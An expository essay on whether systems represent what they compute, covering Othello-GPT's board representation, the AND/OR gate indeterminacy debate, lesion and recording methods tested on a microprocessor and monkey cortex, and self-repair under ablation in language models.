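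Bechtel seems to have the better argument. The governor would pass the tests that researchers apply to neural networks, since one can read the speed from the angle of the arms, and holding them at 57 degrees while the engine runs slowly would make the valve close as if the engine were running fast. Because of the delay that van Gelder mentions, the arms can also misrepresent the speed. Just after a load comes off, they are still at the old angle, and the valve setting is wrong for the new speed. The philosopher Anthony Chemero has asked what talk of representation adds once we have the equations. It adds an account of what the arms are for and which part is at fault when a stiff hinge makes the engine surge. Van Gelder is right, though, that nothing in the governor compares speed with a target or computes a correction in a separate step, so his example is stronger against that algorithm than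 against representation.

### A theorem about general agents

Kirsh and Clark and Toribio argued from examples. Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result on the same question in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the state fully.
- Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
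- The agent takes goals as inputs, including sequences of up to n steps and choices between such sequences, for n greater than 1.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability p, with an error of at most √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For an optimal agent (δ = 0), with p = 0.7 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.065. The bound shrinks towards zero as goals get longer.

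The proof uses an agent's choices between bets to estimate a probability. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it with a probability of 0.7, which the investigator does not know. The agent gets a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start with action A and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or start with action B and have it open more than k times. A good agent starts with the action for the more likely outcome. The chance of at most six openings is 35 per cent, and the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent. So the agent chooses B when k is 6 and A when k is 7. This switch lets the investigator estimate that the probability is about 0.7. More pushes give a more precise estimate.

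The theorem implies that the agent contains the model only in the sense that the information is there and affects what the agent does. It does not imply that the agent has a separate model that it consults, because the investigator recovers the model from the agent's behaviour without looking inside. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions, yet no entry in it would represent the probability that the door opens.

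Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that are good only at one-step goals, because their choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The theorem doesn't apply to Allen, partly because Allen sees only part of the room and does not take arbitrary goals. So the theorem doesn't contradict Brooks's conclusion about simple robots. It does limit the hypothesis, because any system that reliably achieves varied multi-step goals in such an environment must embody accurate predictions about it. How much of intelligence consists of achieving such goals is still an open question.

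### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that became a test case for whether networks trained only to predict sequences build world models. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Finding the legal moves therefore requires knowing what is on the board, which is not given directly in a list of earlier moves.

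For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without a quarter of the possible games did almost as well on the missing ones.

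Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, but probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a changed disc, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the changed board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

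In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained why the linear probes had failed. The network predicts moves for both players, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black. Linear probes trained on those labels worked well, and adding a vector to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found similar board features across them, so the board representation is probably not peculiar to one network.

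Othello-GPT represents the board, by the standard that researchers can read the state and then change it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin and colleagues found that the network computes the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. A programmer would instead write one general procedure for flipping discs and apply it in all eight directions. One of the network's rules is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who moved. This is often true and sometimes false, and the network gets the right answer by combining many such rules. The finding is compatible with the intervention results, because a network can hold a usable board and still update it with many partial rules.

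A patchwork is more likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions, so researchers have also tested coherence directly. Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues proposed two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. A network trained on random Othello games did well on these tests. One trained on championship games did badly, although nearly all its moves were legal. In the same paper, a network trained on New York taxi routes almost always gave valid directions, but its accuracy fell to 67 per cent when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets. A network can thus make mostly legal moves without having a coherent model, and whether it has one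 depends heavily on its training data.

Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues went further in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave trained networks small amounts of new data and examined how the networks generalised from it. An Othello network tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. This test measures what a network learns easily after more training, which may differ from what it computed before. Still, the result fits the task, since the network is trained only to predict the next move. A transformer can also look back over the whole list of moves at every turn, much as Allen took new sonar readings every second, so it has little need to carry a complete board from one turn to the next.

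## A gate that is both AND and OR

Brooks and his critics agreed about how Allen and Herbert worked but disagreed about whether to call any of it representation. Their dispute suggests that researchers can establish what a system computes before debating what it represents, but many philosophers think this is impossible, because nobody can say what a physical system computes without saying what its states represent.

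The standard example is a device with two input wires and one output wire, each at either a high voltage (5 V) or a low one (0 V). The output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers use such devices as logic gates by treating the voltages as 1s and 0s. If high voltage means 1, this is an AND gate, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. But physics does not determine which voltage means 1. If low voltage means 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same device is an OR gate.

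| Input voltages | Output voltage | High = 1 (AND) | Low = 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The same gate can be read as AND or OR because "not both high" means the same as "at least one low". Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, count twelve of the sixteen possible two-input gates that have this ambiguity. The other four copy or invert one of their inputs, and they stay the same when the labels swap. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe the general phenomenon as a fixed physical system that could be computing any of several functions, with no fact that settles which. The rest of the dispute is about whether there is such a fact.

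### Letting content decide

The semantic view holds that what a system's states represent helps determine which computation the system performs. The slogan "no computation without representation" sums up this view, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) credits it to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Mark Sprevak used the gate to argue for the view in 2010. He argued that we can't say whether the device computes AND or OR until we know whether 5 V represents 1 or 0, so identifying the computation requires knowing at least that much about what its states represent.

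*The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) describes a device that can be read as either an AND gate or an OR gate without swapping the labels 0 and 1, which makes the ambiguity harder to dismiss as a matter of convention. The device distinguishes three voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. If low and medium both count as 0, the device is an AND gate. If medium and high both count as 1, it is an OR gate. The readings differ in whether medium counts as the same state as low or as high, and Shagrir argues that what the states represent in the wider task determines how to group them.

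The most serious objection is that this makes some theories of the mind circular. A theorist might hope to explain how brain states get their meaning partly by describing the computations they take part in. If we need the meanings to identify the computations, the explanation presupposes what it was meant to explain. Shagrir replies that such a theorist can escape the circle by also explaining, without appealing to meaning, how the states get their meaning. But computation attracted these theorists largely because they hoped to identify computations before explaining meaning, and this reply gives up that hope.

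A related worry is that content plays no causal role. A pocket calculator would go through the same electrical steps if its digits stood for apples and oranges. Shagrir agrees, but distinguishes what drives a process from what makes it a process of a certain kind. Similarly, a well-forged banknote passes through a vending machine exactly as a real one does, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from.

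Shagrir lists Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie among the philosophers who think that computation is sensitive to content. In a 2009 paper, *The role of representation in computation*, they argued that nobody can explain digital or analogue computation without representation. Their best case is the analogue computer, in which a voltage may rise and fall just as a weight on a spring does. If the voltage represents the weight's position because of this resemblance, then the feature that gives the voltage its content also drives the rest of the machine. This argument is harder to apply to the gate, since 5 V doesn't resemble "true" any more than 0 V does.

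### Letting the mechanism decide

Gualtiero Piccinini is the best-known opponent of the semantic view. He wrote in *Computation without Representation*, on Brains Blog, that people may interpret computations but the interpretation is not part of what identifies them. On his mechanistic view, how a system's parts are organised and what they do to one another determine which computation it performs. He does not reject representation itself, and Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue in *Neural Representations Observed* that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory.

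Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, defines a digit as any discrete physical state that a component responds to, and a processor as a component that turns digits into other digits. If A is the 0 V digit and B is the 5 V digit, the gate outputs B when both inputs are B, and A otherwise. Dewhurst considers this a complete account of what the gate computes. Whether it is AND or OR is a separate question about how someone uses it. He accepts the odd consequence that a physical system's logic depends on its computation, not the other way round.

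On Dewhurst's view, two engineers who put opposite labels on this gate have the same computation, while on Sprevak's argument they have different ones. They also disagree about a mirror-image gate, whose output is high whenever either input is high. If one engineer uses the original gate with high as 1 and another uses the mirror image with low as 1, both have an AND gate, so on Sprevak's argument they have the same computation. But if the two devices are wired into one circuit and each receives 0 V and 5 V, the original outputs 0 V and the mirror image 5 V. Dewhurst concludes that they compute different things, although he grants that there may be no difference between them in isolation.

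But if exact voltages matter this much, perhaps no two devices compute the same thing, since no two are physically identical. Dewhurst admits he is unsure how best to answer this objection. Fresco and Miłkowski think he concedes too much. They count two systems as computing the same thing if they have the same number of digits and of processing units and the same relations between input digits and output digits. A gate whose low range starts at 0.1 V then computes the same thing as one whose low range starts at 0.11 V, or one that runs on water pressure.

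That is a sensible repair, but ignoring the voltages brings back a version of the original problem. Exchanging the letters A and B in the description of the first gate produces a description of its mirror image. Doherty, in *Computational Individuation*, extends this to a whole circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Exchanging 0 and 1 everywhere turns every AND gate into an OR gate and every OR gate into an AND gate, but leaves the NOT gates and the overall structure unchanged. So 0 and 1 occupy the same kind of place in the structure. Doherty infers that if a digit is nothing more than its place, 0 and 1 would be the same digit, which is absurd.

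Dewhurst can answer that the digits differ physically, but this brings back the problem that no two devices are alike. A better answer is that two things can be interchangeable and still be two things, like the ends of a symmetrical dumbbell. Structure can require two digits without determining which is which. On Fresco and Miłkowski's account, the surrounding system determines whether a gate serves as AND or as OR.

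### Egan's gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan includes mathematical content in the theory of computation but leaves everyday content out. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she describes a system as adding if we can map its physical states to numbers so that entering the state for n and then the state for m causes it to enter the state for n + m. The numbers are the states' mathematical content. She also discusses a theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the cup at (5, 3), the movement needed is (3, 2). A mariner who knows the bearings and distances of the home port and a buried treasure could work out a course by the same subtraction. Egan identifies the computation by its mathematical function, regardless of whether it is used to reach a cup or find treasure.

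In *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan calls the claim that a brain state represents a cup a gloss, an informal description that suits the theorist's purposes. One such purpose is to sort a system's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. In the old puzzle about what the frog's prey detector represents, she thinks theorists may choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its ecosystem, "food" to explain its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. Brooks similarly claims that representations are in the eye of the observer, but Egan thinks the mathematical description captures something real about the system's causal organisation.

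The gate poses a problem for the distinction between the mathematics and the gloss. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects a single gate to a robot arm in two ways. His gate is the mirror image of the one in the table above, but the example works with either. The arm has two pressure pads.

- In one set-up, a pad sends a high voltage when something presses it, and the arm moves when the gate's output is high. The arm then moves only if something presses both pads, and the natural explanation is that the gate computes AND.
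- In the other, a pad sends a low voltage when something presses it, and the arm moves when the output is low. Now pressure on either pad moves the arm, and the natural explanation is that the gate computes OR.

The gate is the same in both set-ups, so something outside it must determine which function explains the movement. Shagrir argues that the voltages represent pressure differently in the two cases. If he is right, everyday content helps determine the mathematical content, so Egan can't treat the mathematical content as essential and the everyday content as a gloss.

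Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* (Brains Blog) that the outside facts are causal. They are facts about which voltages reach the gate and what the gate then does, and we can state them all without saying that anything represents anything. She seems to be right, since a technician with the wiring diagram could predict every movement of the arm without any view about what the voltages represent. But Shagrir is right that the gate's own organisation doesn't determine whether it computes AND or OR, so "this gate computes AND" has to be a claim about the gate in its surroundings.

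Shagrir adds that the ambiguity can extend to the whole system. In the first set-up, "the arm moves if something presses both pads" is an AND, and "the arm stays still if either pad is free" is an OR. This ambiguity matters little, because the two sentences state the same fact and lead to the same predictions. We prefer the first because we are interested in when the arm moves.

### Content that explains success

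If content is more than a gloss, something has to determine it. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea starts from the outcomes that a system brings about reliably across varied conditions and that evolution or learning has stabilised. On his account, a state's content is the condition it tracks, or the structure it mirrors, when that tracking or mirroring explains how the system achieves those outcomes. Whether a representation is correct then explains whether the system succeeds or fails.

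In the shading network from the 1980s, for example, training kept the hidden units' weights because their activations varied with the direction and amount of curvature, which reduced the network's errors. By Shea's standard, the units should therefore represent curvature, even though they respond most strongly to edges.

Egan objected that Shea's account hides a pragmatic choice by the theorist and that it leaves content with nothing to explain. The first objection has some force, since someone has to decide which successes to explain and in how much detail. On the second, she and Shea disagree less than they seem to. Both need the correlations between internal states and the environment to explain why a system succeeds. Shea thinks some of these correlations amount to content because of their role in that success, while Egan thinks the explanation is complete without the word "content".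 An engineer could use either account to predict when the shading network would fail.

### Labelling a trained network

Researchers face the same choices when they name an activation in a trained network. Suppose a network flags suspicious emails. Input a is 1 if the sender is unknown, and b is 1 if the message contains a link. A hidden unit computes h = (a + b)/2, so its activation is 0, 0.5 or 1. If a researcher counts the unit as "on" above 0.75, it is on only for messages with both an unknown sender and a link. If the threshold is 0.25, it is on for messages with either. The unit has three levels, like Shagrir's gate, and researchers can't tell from recordings of h which threshold is right.

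The right description of h depends on how the next layer uses it. If the only unit that receives h computes max(0, h − 0.5), then activations of 0 and 0.5 have the same effect on the output, and AND is the right description. If it computes min(h, 0.5), then 0.5 and 1 have the same effect, and OR is right. If a later unit multiplies h by a weight, both labels are wrong, because the output depends on the number of warning signs. A researcher can tell which case applies by setting h to each of the three values in turn and observing the output.

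This works because the researcher already knows what a and b are and what the output is for. Geiger and colleagues argue more generally that if a system's inputs and outputs already have content, the causal role of the states in between does much to determine their content. They require that a state carry the information, that the system use it for the task, and that the state be capable of misrepresenting.

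Experimenters still choose what to look for. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* on the Brains Blog, Egan agrees that they have to look for a variable, such as a stimulus feature, to identify the neural states that matter. Someone who looks for "contains a link" may find it in a unit that actually tracks underlined text, if the two always occur together in the test messages. Testing underlined text without a link would separate them. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that the ordinary methods scientists use to choose between physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description, and this test would be a simple example. Curtis-Trudel adds that a system has only one computational identity once a labelling scheme is fixed, so researchers who publish their labels with their findings at least give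 others a definite claim to test. Formal tests of whether a network carries out an algorithm also need such a labelling.

The task matters most when the network makes an error. Suppose the email network behaves like an AND gate on every message except those from one unknown sender, which it lets through even with a link. It could be computing AND with a mistake, or correctly computing a slightly different function that has an exception for that sender. Geiger and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, such a system implements the function with the exception, because that function matches its causal behaviour everywhere. Calling the exception a mistake requires a standard from outside the network's current workings, such as the labels on its training data. If that sender's messages had been labelled safe, the same weights would produce no mistake.

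## Recording and lesion methods tested on a microprocessor and on monkeys

Knowing what a system's inputs and outputs mean helps researchers label the states in between, but they still have to find those states and work out what they do. Neuroscientists mostly do this by recording from neurons and by silencing them. These methods are hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the correct answers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on a microprocessor, which engineers had designed and fully understood.

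The system was the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run the old games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an experimental animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game without player input, and could record every transistor perfectly.

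Textbooks on computer architecture describe how a microprocessor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers from its registers (small internal stores) to a unit that adds them. The adder consists of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least part of this hierarchy.

### The Donkey Kong transistors

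In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Lesions to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, lesions to 200 stopped two, and lesions to 186 stopped only one. Lesions to the rest, about 45 per cent, stopped none. By the usual logic of lesion studies, each of the 186 is necessary for one particular game, and a researcher might conclude that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

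No transistor is specific to one game. Each one helps to carry out some small operation, such as a step in an addition, for any program that needs it. But a lesion can make a transistor look as if it were specific to one game. Suppose a lesion fixes the carry into the eights column of a binary adder at 1. The sum 5 + 6 still comes out as 11, because it carries a 1 into that column anyway, but 2 + 3 comes out as 13. A game whose opening instructions need only sums like 5 + 6 will start normally, and another game will crash. So the lesion result depends on the code the chip was running as well as on the transistor, and it would probably change with a different set of games. Jonas and Kording think lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could make the chip repeat a single operation, but they add that it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that makes an animal's brain do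 only one thing.

The recording methods also produced misleading results. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the chip's design shows that the five they present have no direct role in setting it. Their activity and the screen's brightness probably both change with the stage of the game. Concluding from the tuning that these transistors set the brightness would be a worse error than calling one of Lehky and Sejnowski's curvature units an edge detector, since that unit does help to process the image.

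In a sample of 64 transistors, almost every pair was only weakly correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors switch independently was badly wrong about how many switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neural tissue and have hoped to learn from it how neurons interact, but in the chip it arises from very simple interactions. Average activity within regions of the chip showed rhythms that differed from place to place, much as brain signals do, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

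Granger causality analysis of regions of the chip gave partly correct results. The method tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past provides. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall. In Donkey Kong, it wrongly linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

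The most accurate result came from dimension reduction, which summarises the activity of many units with a few patterns. Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six patterns, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the clock that paces the chip, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. The chip uses both signals, but knowing this does not explain how it adds or runs a game. So a researcher can find information that a system uses and still be far from understanding its computation.

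### Is a brain enough like a chip?

Brains and trained networks differ from the 6502 in ways that might make these methods work better on them. Jonas and Kording note that neurons are analogue and noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and work in parallel to a degree that no processor matches. Neurons also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But Jonas and Kording argue that brains, like the chip, contain parts that change their role, rhythms that may act as clocks, and a few connections that matter much more than the rest. They see little reason to expect the methods to mean more when applied to a brain.

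Lesion results from a microprocessor may not carry over to neural networks. The chip has few spare parts, so 44 per cent of single-transistor lesions stopped every game, whereas the pronunciation network NETtalk got worse only gradually as Sejnowski and Rosenberg disturbed its weights. In a system that spreads its work over many units, a single lesion may reveal less than it does in a chip, and an average over a population of units may reveal more. The chip also gets its task from a program stored outside it, so the same transistors serve every game. NETtalk's task is built into its weights, so it makes sense to ask which of its units help with vowels. A language model is an intermediate case, since it has learned weights but takes its instructions from a prompt.

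The experiment doesn't show how often these methods mislead neuroscientists. But tuning curves, regional rhythms and weak pairwise correlations turned up in a microprocessor, where they explain almost nothing, so finding them in a brain is not a sign that the analysis has worked.

### A decision signal and what happened without it

Researchers can test whether a brain signal has the function it appears to have by recording it and then silencing the neurons that carry it. A well-known signal to test comes from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey's parietal cortex. Many neurons there each respond when the monkey is about to look at a particular place. When the monkey watches motion and reports its direction by looking at one of two targets, the firing of these neurons gradually rises or falls, faster when the motion is clearer. A running total of the evidence would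 behave the same way, and an influential model holds that LIP neurons either add up the evidence or reflect the adding.

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested that idea in two monkeys. The animals watched 19 small striped patches for about a second. Some patches drifted together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest flickered. The researchers recorded from LIP and from the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to motion.

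They measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same. A neuron's choice probability is the chance that it fired more on a trial where the monkey made the choice the neuron favours than on a trial where the monkey made the other choice. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing does not predict the choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. On the recordings alone, LIP looks much more closely involved in the decision.

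Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one area or the other. Electrodes a millimetre away confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing, and the researchers estimated that the silence extended about 2.5 millimetres in every direction. To describe the monkeys' choices, they fitted the curve

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α))),

where P is the probability of choosing one of the targets, x is the strength of the motion towards it, β is the monkey's sensitivity and α is its bias.

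In six sessions, silencing MT reduced β by 68.5 per cent. In 21 sessions, silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 per cent, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and α hardly changed. If β starts at 2 with no bias, a monkey facing motion of strength 1 chooses correctly 88 per cent of the time. Silencing MT would lower that to 65 per cent, and silencing LIP would lower it to 87 per cent. Moving the stimulus out of the region of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons cover restored normal performance, so drowsiness from the drug did not explain the impairment.

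A failed injection could also explain the LIP result, but Katz and colleagues controlled for this with another task, in which two targets flashed briefly and the monkey was rewarded for looking at either remembered position. Silencing LIP made the animals choose the target on the side of the visual field opposite the silenced hemisphere about 9 per cent less often and made their eye movements less accurate. The researchers also looked for signs that other areas had taken over, but performance showed no trend within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side that the silenced hemisphere serves, to keep the other hemisphere from helping, and again saw no clear change. Two experiments with the classic moving dots gave the same result. They concluded that LIP's decision signals did not appear critical for these decisions and might be feedback from elsewhere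 or an effect of long training, though LIP might still contribute alongside other areas that can compensate for its loss.

### Deficits that fade

Katz and colleagues had placed a choice target in the part of the visual field affected by the LIP injection, with the motion elsewhere. Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, compared this arrangement with one that put the motion in the affected region. According to the University of Chicago's *Study examines role of posterior parietal cortex in recognizing and categorizing images*, a monkey might have to look at a green spot if dots moved up and to the left and at a red spot if they moved the opposite way. Silencing LIP impaired decisions in both arrangements, but more when the dots were in the affected region than when the targets were. This is evidence that LIP has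 a causal role, mainly in evaluating what the animal sees. It gives less support to the idea that the gradual rise in firing is the decision being made, because physiologists had usually recorded that rise with a target in the neuron's field.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues returned to the target arrangement in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022) and examined the earliest trials. They silenced about one and a half times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues had. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first hundred trials after inactivation, all four chose the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right about 60 per cent of the time when the correct answer was on that side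 and 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other.

The bias mostly disappeared within about 500 trials, although recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. It also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol. In the fourth, a different drug acted on an engineered receptor in the LIP neurons, and changes in the dose could have hidden such a trend. At the end of the experiment, the two monkeys tested with treats still preferred one on the unaffected side. So some other part of the brain had compensated in the trained task, but the animals had not recovered in general.

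Katz and colleagues saw no deficit even at the start. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections in that study left enough working neurons near the silenced tissue to take over quickly. They also suggest that conspicuous drifting patches may let an animal decide without adding up evidence over time, in which case LIP would contribute little. Both explanations are plausible, but Jeurissen and colleagues did not test the first by repeating the earlier task with larger injections.

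Silencing LIP in one hemisphere biased the monkeys' choices but had an inconsistent effect on their sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both answers, so one would expect a bias. The findings now favour LIP as one of several areas that contribute to these decisions, but it is still unclear whether LIP itself adds up the evidence.

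Jeurissen and colleagues sum up the general lesson as "causation does not imply necessity". As with ablation in a network, a null result may mean only that another part can perform the same function, and in a brain that part may even learn the function during the experiment. Researchers can sometimes detect such a substitute by silencing more of the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a part of the mouse cortex whose activity predicts the animal's next movement. When one hemisphere was briefly silenced, the activity there quickly returned to its normal pattern, but when both were briefly silenced, it did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

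The effect of silencing a brain region can also exaggerate the region's role in a behavior. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region immediately disrupted singing, while birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that receive the region's output.

### Decoding from brain scans

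Many studies of the human brain have no lesion test. In multi-voxel pattern analysis, researchers train a classifier to predict what a person is seeing or doing from the pattern of activity across many small volumes of a brain scan. In a 2019 paper, J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argued that a classifier's success does not show that the region represents that information. They called the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum". Lampinen and colleagues cite their paper for the point that inferring content from decoding can be logically invalid.

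The experimenter's classifier receives the whole region's activity at once, along with the correct labels during training. The areas that receive the region's signals may have neither, so the brain may not use everything the classifier can decode. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision by Grootswagers and others (2018), in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those patterns predicted how people categorised it. Linking decoded patterns to behaviour narrows down which ones the brain might use, but the evidence is still correlational, as it is with choice probability.

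Almost the same criticism applies to artificial networks. *Understanding Large Language Models (2026)* describes linear probes as essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, and probes do find information in language models that the models do not need for their task. But anyone with a language model's weights can run the lesion test that human studies lack, on any part of the model and as often as they like.

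### Self-repair in language models

Ablating part of a language model raises the same problem as silencing LIP, because other components can make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out how large this effect is for one simple skill. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, retrieve the name and raise its score. Others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the score of whichever name the model is about to produce.

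The researchers measured the lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They calculated the repair by subtracting the drop in this lead from the direct contribution they had removed. When they ablated the ten most important retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Changes in other heads and layers supplied 0.51 of this, and the copy-suppression heads, which had less of a signal to suppress, supplied 0.32. The remainder came from a rescaling step just before the output.

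Smaller models compensated much more for the removed heads. Gupta and colleagues removed the same contribution of 0.5 logits from each of the models they compared in the Pythia family, which share their training data. The model with 410 million parameters made up the whole loss and ended slightly ahead of where it had started, while the model with 12 billion parameters was still 0.38 logits down. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that these heads hardly matter in the small model, though they do the same job there. A second model family showed the same trend, but the study covered only this one kind of retrieval, so it is too early to say that ablations showing no effect are generally more trustworthy in large models.

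Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a network that seem to repair the damage from an ablation were already opposing the ablated signal, rather than switching on in response to its loss. Suppose one unit adds 10 to the output and a later unit subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the first unit adds. The output is 6. Removing the first unit lowers the output to 0, a fall of 6, although the unit's direct contribution was 10. The later unit seems to have repaired a loss of 4, but it followed the same rule before and after the ablation.

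Ablation can't distinguish such a counterweight from a backup that switches on only when a signal disappears, because it tests only one change to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened the signal from those neurons step by step, finally reversing it, and measured the responses of 81 later components. A straight line fit the responses of 68 components, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between. The response of a backup with a threshold would have stayed flat and then jumped. However, the researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere in the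 models.

If they are right, this kind of self-repair is less of a threat to ablation than the monkey results might suggest. In the example, the output does depend on the first unit by 6, and the mistake is to expect 10. The monkeys' brains changed over hundreds of trials, but a language model's weights stay fixed during ablation, so whatever makes up for the loss was already in the network, where researchers can look for it.

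### Networks with known workings

Jonas and Kording proposed that neuroscientists test their methods on processors before relying on them for brains. AI researchers now build neural networks for the same purpose, which removes the objection that a chip is the wrong sort of system. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes benchmarks built with known circuits as the clearest established source of correct answers for methods that locate circuits. One way to make such a network is to write a short program, such as one that counts how many earlier letters in a text were "x", and use a compiler called Tracr to convert it into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check a method's results against the program. In one line of work, they train a second model to recover the complete program from the compiled weights.

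Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, designed networks by hand to classify points on a plane by quadrant, then used them to test a new method. In one network, four first-layer neurons detect whether x is positive, x is negative, y is positive or y is negative, and the next layer combines these signals into quadrants. The method gradually suppresses a group of neurons and records which others change with them. It recovered the design, since the earliest links to appear joined each quadrant's neuron to the two detectors it depends on. The links ran in both directions, although signals in the network only travel forward, because the method suppresses a neuron by moving the input point. The links show which neurons belong together, but a researcher needs other evidence to know which drives which.

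Bleher then applied the method to networks of the same shape that had learned the task, and it found structures with up to 365 elements, compared with at most 23 in the handmade networks. Size alone doesn't show that training produced a richer organisation, because networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, gave structures of similar size. For one of the two network shapes, five of the twelve random structures were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quadrant. Jonas and Kording's brain-like rhythms called for the same caution, and testing a method on random networks is an easy way to apply it.

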